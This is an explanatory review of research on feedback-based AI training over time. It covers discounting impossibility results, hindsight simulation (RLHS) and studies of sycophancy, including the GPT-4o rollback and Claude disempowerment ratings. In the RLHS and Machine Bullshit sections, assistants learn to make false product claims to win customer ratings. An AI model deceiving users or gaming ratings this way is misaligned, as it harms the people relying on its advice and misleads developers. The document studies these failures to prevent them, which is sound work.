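Expected utility and dynamic consistency imply that a plan's value is its immediate reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. This holds for each objective and for the combination, which has its own discount factor γ. By a 1955 theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, expected utility and Pareto indifference imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant. Sensitivity means that neither weight, w₁ or w₂, is zero.

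Now compare two futures that begin with the same action. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in value between what follows, according to each objective. The difference between the two futures today can be computed by discounting each objective separately and then adding, or by adding first and then discounting the total. Both must give the same answer:

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

If two futures are equally good by the second objective but not by the first, then D₂ = 0 and the equation reduces to γ₁ = γ. If they are equally good by the first but not by the second, then D₁ = 0 and γ₂ = γ. All three discount factors must therefore be equal, which contradicts unrestricted domain.

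Suitable futures exist because the two objectives can rank three policies in opposite orders. Randomizing between the top and bottom policies in the right proportion then produces a mixture that is exactly as good as the middle policy under one objective but not under the other.

### Which premise to give up

Pitis acknowledges that theorists dispute both the mixing axiom and dynamic consistency. But rejecting them is no defense of ordinary reinforcement learning, because an agent that maximizes one reward function with one γ already satisfies both.

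Galperti and Strulovici (2013) challenge dynamic consistency more directly in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*. They argue that truly forward-looking people care about their overall well-being in future periods, not only the pleasure of each moment, and that this necessarily makes them time-inconsistent. If they are right, inconsistency in an evaluator isn't evidence of a mistake. It would still harm an agent that keeps making plans and dropping them, as it does a procrastinator.

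Pitis worries instead that consistency lets people's initial preferences determine everything the agent does later, because a consistent agent never departs from its original plan.

Pareto indifference excludes some concern for equality. Suppose one coin toss decides whether two people both win or both lose, and another decides which one of them wins. Each person has an even chance of winning either way and may not mind which toss the agent uses. An agent that dislikes unequal outcomes would still prefer the first toss. In a laboratory experiment by Jackson and Yariv, about two thirds of those choosing for a group gave some weight to equality as well as to the total. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but evaluators often disagree about them.

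Giving up either unrestricted domain or sensitivity is unattractive for an agent that is supposed to serve several people. The first means accepting only objectives with the same discount factor, in which case a fixed weighted sum works, and the second means ignoring some objectives altogether.

Pitis instead drops the unlisted assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to the combined preference. The best plan in the example is to play once and then work, which the agent can follow only if it knows whether it has already played. A fixed reward for each action can't produce this plan because every day looks the same, so the better action never changes.

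### Weights that change over time

The remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one day, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. Playing on day two is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The agent calculated the same values the day before, so it follows its plan to work.

To combine objectives that discount time differently, the agent needs to store only one extra number per objective. If the discount factors are constant, a count of the days is enough. The combined rewards depend on history, and all the premises hold if the agent compares only futures that share the same past. Pitis does not specify the combined discount factor and warns against picking one just because it seems to work.

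The drawback is that objectives with slower discounting come to dominate. The weight of play relative to work is multiplied by 5/9 each day, so after ten days it is below 0.3%. If the two objectives belonged to two people, the more impatient person would soon have almost no influence.

One of the two compromises Pitis offers is *N-step commitment*, in which the agent follows the shifting weights for N steps and then resets them. The first day's planner loses little, since playing once and working for 30 days is already worth more than working forever, whatever happens afterwards. In the example, the agent would play once every N days.

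*Historical discounting* replaces the sudden reset with a gradual one. At each step, the new weight is η times the shifted weight plus (1 − η) times the weight that current preferences would give, with η from 0 to 1. Pitis tests this in a version of the example in which tastes change over the first ten steps, from wanting play right away to valuing it only after a long break.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first day's planner |
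|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the original planner loses almost nothing and the agent still adapts eventually, but it takes 50 steps to act on a change of taste that was complete after 10. This is one small example with hand-picked numbers, and the right η depends on how much weight the past should have.

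A designer could also impose a single discount factor on every objective. Pitis raises the possibility that some discount rate is objectively correct, which would remove the impossibility, but doesn't argue for one. In the work-and-play example, a shared γ makes the agent consistent, but play earns 0.5 every day and work earns 0.3, so the agent plays forever at any shared γ. The procrastinator also plays forever, but without intending to. To get the agent to work, the designer would also have to reconsider the sizes of the rewards.

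### Groups with different discount rates

Economists found a similar impossibility result for groups that share a stream of consumption, such as a household. Jackson and Yariv imagine Constantine, with a discount factor of 0.5, and Patience, with 0.8, who maximize the sum of their satisfaction. Ten units each today are worth 20 in total, and 15 units each tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15, although neither would reverse their choice this way alone.

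When a group averages its members' discounted values, the impatient members' weight fades faster, so the group looks more patient about distant dates than about near ones. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight at delay t is 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic curve. Jackson and Yariv prove that a group preference that respects unanimous agreement and is time-consistent in their sense must follow the discounting of a single member. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) contains a related result for gambles over when a reward arrives.

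Jackson and Yariv also asked laboratory participants to choose for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants favored the present as Constantine and Patience do, and fewer than 2% made choices that were consistent over time.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that both the theorem and the experiment conflate separate properties. Participants made each choice only once, so their answers show that groups violate stationarity, which compares near and distant options at one moment, but not whether people later abandon their plans. They argue that the theorem also assumes the group uses the same weights whenever it decides. If each member's weight instead shrinks over time by that member's discount factor, the group can be consistent without a dictator. Pitis's remedy for agents uses the same rule.

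Whether the weights should shift depends on who is in the group. Millner and Heal describe twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers. A planner who still gives them equal weight would take money from Bertha and give it to Ada. Most people would find that transfer unfair, and shifting the weights prevents it.

They contrast this with a nation that extracts oil over several generations. Each generation decides according to its own members' views, so constant weights describe what is likely to happen, including reversals. An agent that serves one household for years resembles the twins' planner, while a public service whose users keep changing is closer to the oil case.

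### Reward models fitted to many evaluators

In the laptop advice example, the pleasing answer is worth +3 in week 0 and −1 in each of the next five weeks, and the honest answer is worth 0. Suppose one evaluator has γ = 0.5 per week and another has γ = 0.95, and both foresee every week correctly. The impatient evaluator values the pleasing answer at +2.03 and the patient one at −1.30, for a total of +0.73. If a developer asks them today which answer the assistant should give next week, the values become +1.02 and −1.23, for a total of −0.22. The total therefore favors the pleasing answer for this week but the honest answer for next week.

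Pooled comparisons show the same reversal. Under the formula that Christiano and colleagues used to turn values into choice probabilities, these evaluators would on average pick the pleasing answer 55% of the time when choosing for now and 48% of the time when choosing for next week. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices would therefore favor the pleasing answer if the developer asked about now, and the other answer if the developer asked about next week. No fixed reward with a single γ can match both results, because a week's delay multiplies the difference between the two answers' total rewards by γ, which can't change its sign.

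Both evaluators can be consistent even when their combined preferences reverse. A developer who sees the reversal in pooled data might conclude that people are short-sighted and correct for a bias that nobody has. Recording who gave each verdict would help the developer tell whether the reversal comes from individual evaluators or from pooling their verdicts, and would let the developer set each person's weight deliberately. But the developer would still have to learn each evaluator's discount factor, and choices alone may not reveal it.

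Pitis extends the impossibility result to choice probabilities of this kind, but argues for the extension on practical grounds rather than deriving it from the axioms. The extension covers methods that add utilities. Pooling raw comparisons averages probabilities instead, so the theorem applies to it only loosely.

An algorithm that maximizes one reward function with a constant γ has consistent preferences by construction, so the theorem also doesn't predict that a trained assistant will procrastinate. The algorithm may misrepresent the people it learned from, but the resulting loss can be small. In the work-and-play example, an agent that works every day gets 3.00 out of a possible 3.20. Pitis leaves open how large the loss tends to be in general.

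This problem doesn't arise when evaluators share a discount factor, even if they disagree about everything else. It can also hardly arise when each episode is a single response, as with InstructGPT, because the agent has no later step at which to change its plan. Differences in patience then affect only how each evaluator weighs the response's expected consequences. They matter more when developers train an agent on long tasks or whole conversations, where it must keep choosing between people who want results now and people who are willing to wait.

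## Feedback given before or after the consequences

Even a single evaluator with steady preferences can reward bad advice when giving foresight feedback, because they predict the consequences partly from what the assistant has just told them.

Suppose the shopper needs a laptop that exports video quickly. Buying a fast one is worth +1, buying a slow one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The maker publishes no export speed, but 30% of laptops in this price range are fast, so buying is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know the speed, the shopper puts the chance that the laptop is fast at 40%, expects −0.2 from buying, and buys nothing. If the assistant claims that the laptop is fast, the shopper puts the chance at 90%, expects +0.8, and buys it. A shopper judging the assistant at the end of the conversation would therefore rate the claim 0.8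 higher than the admission, although the claim leaves the shopper 0.4 worse off on average. An outside evaluator who reads the transcript makes the same mistake unless they know something about laptops that isn't in it.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

*RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, gives this problem a formal definition. A conversation runs until step k, and the person then acts for N more steps. If sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ the person's action and r the reward to that person, the *hindsight value* of what happens is

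U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Let z be the person's state of mind when the conversation ends, including their beliefs. EU(s, z) is then the average value of U if a person in state of mind z acts in a world that is really in state s. Nobody knows s for certain, and the two kinds of feedback use different guesses about it:

- *Foresight value* averages EU(s, z) over the person's own beliefs about s, which depend on z.
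- *Expected hindsight value* averages EU(s, z) over a simulator's beliefs about s, which depend on the simulator's own information.

The person's state of mind z affects foresight value in two ways. It determines what the person does, which is how advice is supposed to work, and what they expect to happen, which is how a false claim raises foresight value. In the expected hindsight value, z affects only the person's actions. The claim that the laptop is fast still makes the shopper buy it, but the simulator determines how fast the laptop turns out to be, and the shopper judges the purchase after finding out.

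### Why an inaccurate simulation can still help

For this to work, the designer has to keep the conversation out of the simulator's input, which is the prompt if the simulator is a language model. Nothing the assistant says can then change how the laptop performs in the simulation. The simulator might wrongly put the chance of a fast laptop at 45% instead of 30%, but the estimated value of the purchase would be −0.1, so the honest answer would still score higher.

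Some errors are harmful despite the simulator's independence. If the simulator puts the chance at 60%, the purchase looks worth +0.2, and training favors whatever persuades the shopper to buy, including the false claim. The assistant can't change the simulator's error, but it can steer shoppers toward products the simulator overrates. Errors that vary unpredictably between products largely cancel out over thousands of examples, but a simulator that overrates every product will train the assistant to sell.

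The theorem in *RLHS* about longer hindsight bounds only the effect of what happens after the evaluator stops watching. That effect is at most γᴺ⁺¹R/(1 − γ), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward per step. With weekly rewards between −1 and +3 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 29 points after two weeks, which guarantees almost nothing, and about 0.19 after 50 weeks. The theorem doesn't cover simulator errors, so the case for simulated outcomes rests on the independence argument and on experiments.

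Independence is also harder to arrange for open-ended advice. A shopping conversation ends in one of a few choices, so the simulator needs only a record of which product the customer bought. But if the assistant writes instructions for speeding up exports, the simulator has to predict what will happen from the instructions themselves, and wrong instructions that sound expert could mislead it as easily as they could a person.

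### From advice to training data

The main experiments use a shopping assistant. Each scenario offers three products from one of ten categories, and each product has eight features, such as a TV's resolution. The assistant can see the features, although some entries are left unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices and needs one particular feature. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, plays the customer. The assistant is a smaller Meta model, either Llama-2-7B from 2023 or Llama-3-8B from 2024. The researchers collect and use the feedback in five steps:

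1. The customer asks about the products and the assistant gives advice.
2. The customer reasons in writing, then chooses one of the three products or buys nothing.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, for example whether the TV turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. After visiting two shops, the customer picks the one with the more satisfactory service.
5. The researchers train the assistant on 10,000 of these comparisons.

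For the comparison group, the researchers left out step 3, so the customer chose between the shops without learning how the purchases had turned out. They call this version RLHF, although a language model gave the training feedback in both groups. The hindsight method extends the period the evaluator judges, but the period the agent optimizes over still ends with the conversation.

The experiments used two main training algorithms. PPO trains the assistant against a reward model, as in InstructGPT. DPO skips the reward model and directly makes the preferred answers more likely.

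How much the customer found out also varied. With *partial hindsight*, the customer learns only about the product they bought, while with *oracle hindsight*, they learn about every product. A customer with partial hindsight can discover that their new TV lacks 8K resolution, but not that the shop had a cheaper TV that would have met their needs.

To measure whether the advice helped, the researchers calculated each customer's *true utility*. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if they buy a product without the required feature, and +1 if the product has it. If the customer also wants the lowest price, the utility of buying a product with the feature is instead the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid.

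### Satisfaction rises while utility falls

When customers gave immediate feedback, their ratings rose steadily during training while their true utility fell sharply. The table shows how Llama-2-7B performed after training, with ratings rescaled to between −1 and 1.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
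| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

No customer can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. Hindsight training made the average positive. The best possible average is below 1, because in some scenarios no product is suitable.

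The ratings with hindsight were much lower, about 3.8 on the original five-point scale compared with 4.9. A company choosing between these two assistants by their ratings would pick the one that harmed its customers. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern with both algorithms.

In one scenario, the customer wanted an 8K TV, but the shop had only 4K models. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them were 8K, and the customer bought the cheaper one for $1,021. The assistant trained with partial hindsight explained that none of the TVs met the requirement, so the customer bought nothing.

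Immediate feedback did significantly more damage with PPO than with DPO. This is what we would expect from Goodhart's law, since PPO keeps searching for new answers that score well on a flawed measure. The experiment in the last row of the table tests the independence argument. Llama-2-7B simulates outcomes less accurately than the 70B model, but its simulations still produced an assistant with positive utility.

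Partial hindsight failed to penalize some bad advice. In a scenario with hidden prices, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, for a utility of 770/950, or about 0.81, and had no way of learning about the better deal. An assistant that wrongly talks a customer out of a good purchase can avoid a penalty for the same reason. The evaluator also still reads the conversation, so the assistant's charm can affect a rating given after the consequences. Hindsight doesn't remove the incentive to influence how people look back on their choices, and in longer tasks, rewarding outcomes can bring back multi-step reward hacking.

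### Did the assistant lose track of the truth?

An assistant might make false claims because training has confused it about the products. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up from the same group, using the models trained with immediate feedback. They built 3,600 shopping scenarios in which they controlled what the assistant knew about one feature of the cheapest product. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

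| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated what the model believed by giving it multiple-choice questions about the product and measuring the probability it assigned to each answer. These beliefs changed much less than its claims. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the association between the true state of the feature and the assistant's claim fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly stopped being committed to reporting the truth, rather than lost track of it. If so, better product data would do little to fix the problem, because the assistant already had the data it contradicted.

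### The study with 200 people

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Both versions were trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten participants used each version. Participants received a product requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the assistant about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Only buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers used these returns to measure regret.

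| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before learning the outcome, participants gave almost equal ratings to the assistant trained on immediate feedback and the one trained with hindsight. After learning it, they lowered the first assistant's rating by more than a point and hardly changed the second's. People who initially rated the hindsight-trained assistant higher also tended to have higher true utility, but there was no significant relationship between initial ratings and true utility for the other assistant. Across the ten scenarios, the rate of false claims was 80% for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and zero for the hindsight-trained one.

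The differences are large and statistically significant, but the evidence is narrower than the sample of 200 participants suggests. The researchers generated the assistants' replies in advance, so people in the same group and scenario chose from the same few replies. A test that treats participants as independent overstates how much is known about other conversations. Participants also shopped for an assigned requirement, did not spend their own money, and could not look up the product elsewhere. A real shopper who checks the maker's website would catch some of the false claims.

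This study is still the strongest evidence that hindsight helps, because the final ratings and purchases came from people, even though the training feedback didn't. It covers a single purchase with one hidden fact that comes to light immediately, so it doesn't show that the method would work when consequences build up over months or when nobody can tell which piece of advice caused them.

### Truthfulness outside the shop

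Training on shopping conversations also changed how the models answered unrelated questions. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and each question in the version used here has one true and one false answer. Compared with the original model, accuracy rose after hindsight training and fell after training on immediate feedback.

In another test, HaluEval, a model decides whether a text contains made-up information. The original Llama-3-8B was right 57% of the time on question answering, 58% on dialogue and 58% on summaries. After training on immediate feedback, it scored 50%, 57% and 51%, and after hindsight training it scored 58%, 62% and 60%. The answers are yes or no, so random guessing would score about 50%. The benefit of hindsight training here was mostly that it avoided the losses seen with immediate feedback, since it improved on the original model by only one to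 four points.

A third benchmark, TrustLLM, covers hallucination, privacy and sycophancy, which it tests by measuring how far a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change. In its July 2026 version, *RLHS* reports that hindsight training consistently outperformed the baselines on all three benchmarks. In one privacy test, models judge whether a use of personal data is acceptable and are scored by a correlation, where higher is better. The original model scored 0.615, compared with 0.603 after training on immediate feedback and 0.664 after hindsight training. Neither kind of training involved privacy, so what the models learned in the shop may be fairly general, though a difference this small could have other causes.

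The July 2026 version adds restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and reports better results than immediate feedback there too. Both settings keep the structure of the shopping task, with eight features per option and prices in three bands. For example, a Japanese restaurant might have fresh fish, lack it, or leave it unspecified, and a data science course might or might not offer a certificate. Neither setting tests advice whose effects depend on how the person carries it out.

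### How well a model can stand in for a customer

The researchers also compared Llama-3.1-70B with human customers on ten of the training scenarios, with 30 people judging each one. The model chose the same shop as the majority of people in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement. A model that agreed with the majority on three quarters of scenarios would still match it on all ten about 6% of the time. Majority votes also don't show how often individuals disagree.

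Larger comparisons have been less reassuring. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. The models were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. They also rated the service too highly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 overestimated the overall score by 18% of the rating scale. On an index of similarity to people, the best model scored 76, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

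Inflated ratings matter less for hindsight training than for a satisfaction survey, because the customer compares two shops, and raising both ratings equally doesn't change the comparison. A weak reaction to mistakes is more serious, since the method needs the customer to rate a shop lower when its product disappoints. *RLHS* predicts that hindsight simulation will improve as AI models get better at predicting the world. But Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, so better models might simulate outcomes more accurately without giving more realistic verdicts.

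*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also describes role-playing models as poor stand-ins for people. According to the paper, developers still commonly use them to train assistants, and earlier work hadn't systematically studied how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's later work with people.

### Simulating longer futures

Other researchers have applied simulated consequences to different tasks. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation and judging the result. A language model plays the user, and the reward combines success at the task with the user's effort and how engaging the conversation is. Simulating more turns, up to three, generally improved results. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the method raised satisfaction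 by 17.6% and cut the time they took by 10.4%.

In this design, the simulated user has to read the assistant's reply to answer it, so the simulation depends on what the assistant says. Wu and colleagues instead base much of the reward on something the assistant's words can't change, such as the correct solution to a math problem. However, the judging ends with the conversation, so nobody finds out whether the finished document served its purpose.

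In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to predict consequences much further ahead. Given a question and a draft answer, the model generates a branching series of events that could follow in society over days, months or years. It also identifies groups that would be affected, such as small business owners, and describes their likely concerns. The assistant uses these predictions to revise its answer, and developers can train it to prefer the revised version. On 100 prompts about indirect harm, the method improved results by more than 20%. It also usually beat other ways of improving answers on existing safety benchmarks, though its win rate on the hardest one was only 50% to 61%.

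The researchers argue that the simulator doesn't need good values, because it only predicts events. But its predictions must be accurate, and it makes them after reading the draft answer, so a persuasive draft might skew them towards good results. The benchmarks measure whether the revised answers look safer, not whether the predicted events would have happened.

### Real outcomes and luck

Data on real consequences would remove the need for a simulator, but it is hard to collect. Denton and colleagues note that studies following people over time don't scale well, and that outcomes are difficult to trace to an assistant when so much else affects a person's life.

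*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that asked people to rate a conversation with an AI assistant, then asked again when it detected a related event, such as an email confirming a hotel booking. Over two weeks, eight participants had 182 recorded conversations and gave follow-up ratings for 71 of them. Trust changed between the two ratings, mostly downward, and participants attributed the changes to things like checking other sources. The result was only just significant (p = 0.045), and trust was one of six qualities they rated. The researchers didn't train a model on the feedback, so the study shows that developers can collect later ratings but not whether using them produces better assistants.

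Feedback given after the consequences are known can also penalize good advice that happened to turn out badly. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, asked 692 people to rate medical decisions. People rated the same decision more favorably when it ended in success than in failure, confirming a 1988 finding known as *outcome bias*.

Even an evaluator without this bias can be misled by seeing only one outcome. Suppose risky advice leads to +1 nine times out of ten and −20 one time in ten, for an average of −1.1, while cautious advice always leads to 0. Under Christiano and colleagues' choice formula, the evaluator prefers the risky advice 73% of the time after a good outcome and almost never after a bad one, or 66% of the time overall. Training on these judgments would favor the risky advice. An evaluator who knew the odds but had seen no outcome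 would choose the cautious advice 75% of the time. A user gets only one outcome, but a simulator can generate a hundred for each piece of advice, so the evaluator sees the bad outcome about as often as it would really happen.

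## Immediate ratings and later effects in deployed assistants

The shopping assistants learned from simulated customers, so they can't show what happens when a company trains on feedback from the public. OpenAI has described such a case. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

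### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an updated model that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

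A signal can lose influence when its weight is reduced, even if its scores stay the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.56 to 0.50. At 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.60 to 0.52.

The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Neither of OpenAI's two posts about the episode reports a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so the claim that this signal contributed to the problem is based on what the company called its "early assessment".

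OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an *A/B test*, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that has learned to get thumbs-up clicks will tend to do well on a test that counts them. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

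The company recognized the problem after two days of monitoring, without having to wait for the consequences of bad advice, and began restoring the old version on April 28. A test for flattery could probably have caught the fault from the replies alone, and the posts contain no account of what happened to people who acted on the advice. The episode is therefore good evidence that immediate approval can mislead a developer at scale, but weak evidence about later harm.

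In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The second post, from May 2, is more detailed but doesn't repeat that promise. It commits OpenAI to testing for sycophancy, blocking a launch over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good, giving expert testers more say, and in some cases letting volunteers try a model before launch. These changes should help catch another sycophantic model, but none of them requires OpenAI to find out how users fare a month later.

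Evidence on what has changed since then is limited. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, note that major providers have begun to let users choose between warm and more businesslike personalities. They also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behavior toward users, such as humor, simulated emotion and talk about themselves. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a scale from 1 to 10. This behavior is related to sycophancy but distinct from it, and most of the period came before OpenAI's promises.

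### Thumbs-up ratings for Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar conflict in conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They searched for *disempowerment potential*, which comes in three forms:

- *Reality distortion*: the assistant could lead someone to false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
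- *Value judgment distortion*: the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over decisions that depend on their values, for example by sending romantic messages that the assistant has scripted word for word.

A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form. More than 95% of its ratings on a test set were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts mild and moderate as agreeing, and the main results depend on the difference between them.

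The researchers applied this method to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common severe form, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it doesn't arise merely because users prefer some subjects, such as relationships, to others, such as debugging code.

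Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened. Users wrote that they had sent a message drafted by Claude and regretted it instantly, or that "it wasn't me". The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when an action or value judgment had gone wrong in this way, but above average when users had come to believe something false. Most users who had acted on such false beliefs expressed no regret.

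This looks like the difference between foresight and hindsight feedback, but the low ratings partly result from the method. The classifier often identified bad outcomes by users' expressions of regret, and users who have just told the assistant they regret what it led them to do are unlikely to click thumbs-up. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because delaying a rating doesn't correct it if the user never discovers the mistake.

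### Who rates, and who comes back

Because users choose whether to rate, ratings can differ between two groups of conversations even when satisfaction doesn't. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with ordinary conversations and 80% with flagged ones. In ordinary conversations, 5% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users click a button, so 67% of the clicks are thumbs-up. If satisfied users in flagged conversations are more grateful and also click 10% of the time, 80% of the clicks there are thumbs-up. A developer who trains on the clicks would favor the flagged behavior whether the gap came from satisfaction or from click rates, but the clicks alone don't establish that users prefer it.

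The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the result could reflect a robust desire to defer to others, as people do with doctors, rather than a weakness of short-term ratings.

The lack of follow-up is the larger problem for judging later benefit. The researchers analyzed each conversation in isolation, so a user who sends the scripted message, loses a friend and never tells Claude counts as unharmed, as does one who expresses regret in a new conversation the next day. They found signs of harmful actions in 0.018% of the December conversations and of adopted false beliefs in 0.048%, and they consider these figures likely lower bounds. They also can't estimate how many users benefited.

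Developers can use human feedback in ways other than training on thumbs clicks, and a further experiment suggests that the choice matters. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. They then used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the best reply from increasingly large sets. If the reward model had favored disempowering replies, as users apparently did, the share of such replies among those selected should have risen as the sets grew, but it hardly changed. The reward model therefore didn't push toward disempowerment, as raw clicks might, but it didn't reliably prevent it either. The model that graded the replies for disempowerment was also noisy, which could have hidden a modest effect.

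### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Randomized experiments avoid self-selected ratings because the researchers decide who gets which assistant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. Half talked to a model that endorsed their behavior about as often as commercial assistants do, and the other half talked to one that disapproved.

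Participants rated the endorsing model's replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to it. They were also more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point, or 10%. In the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, willingness to make repairs fell by 21% and 28%. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of it but didn't weaken its influence.

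These experiments compare approval with disapproval and leave out a neutral model because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how far a sycophantic assistant moves someone who would otherwise have received no advice. In the imagined conflicts, an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong, but the real conflicts had no such verdict, so some participants may have been right not to apologize.

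Cheng and colleagues measured everything in a single session, so they recorded what people intended to do rather than what they did. Their results show that a quality rating can fail to reflect an effect that is already present when the user gives the rating. To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers have to contact the same people again.

### What happens over several weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of a sycophantic assistant over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The assistant immediately gave users the kind of emotional support people usually get from close friends and family. After three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When participants could choose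 between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. An assistant that always agrees could have raised users' expectations of their friends, so their lower satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean that their friendships got worse. But a developer who trained on users' choices would still select the style that made their social interactions less satisfying.

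Kirk and colleagues ran a longer and more detailed trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions, from cold and formal to intensely relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned each participant to one. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

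| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 points |
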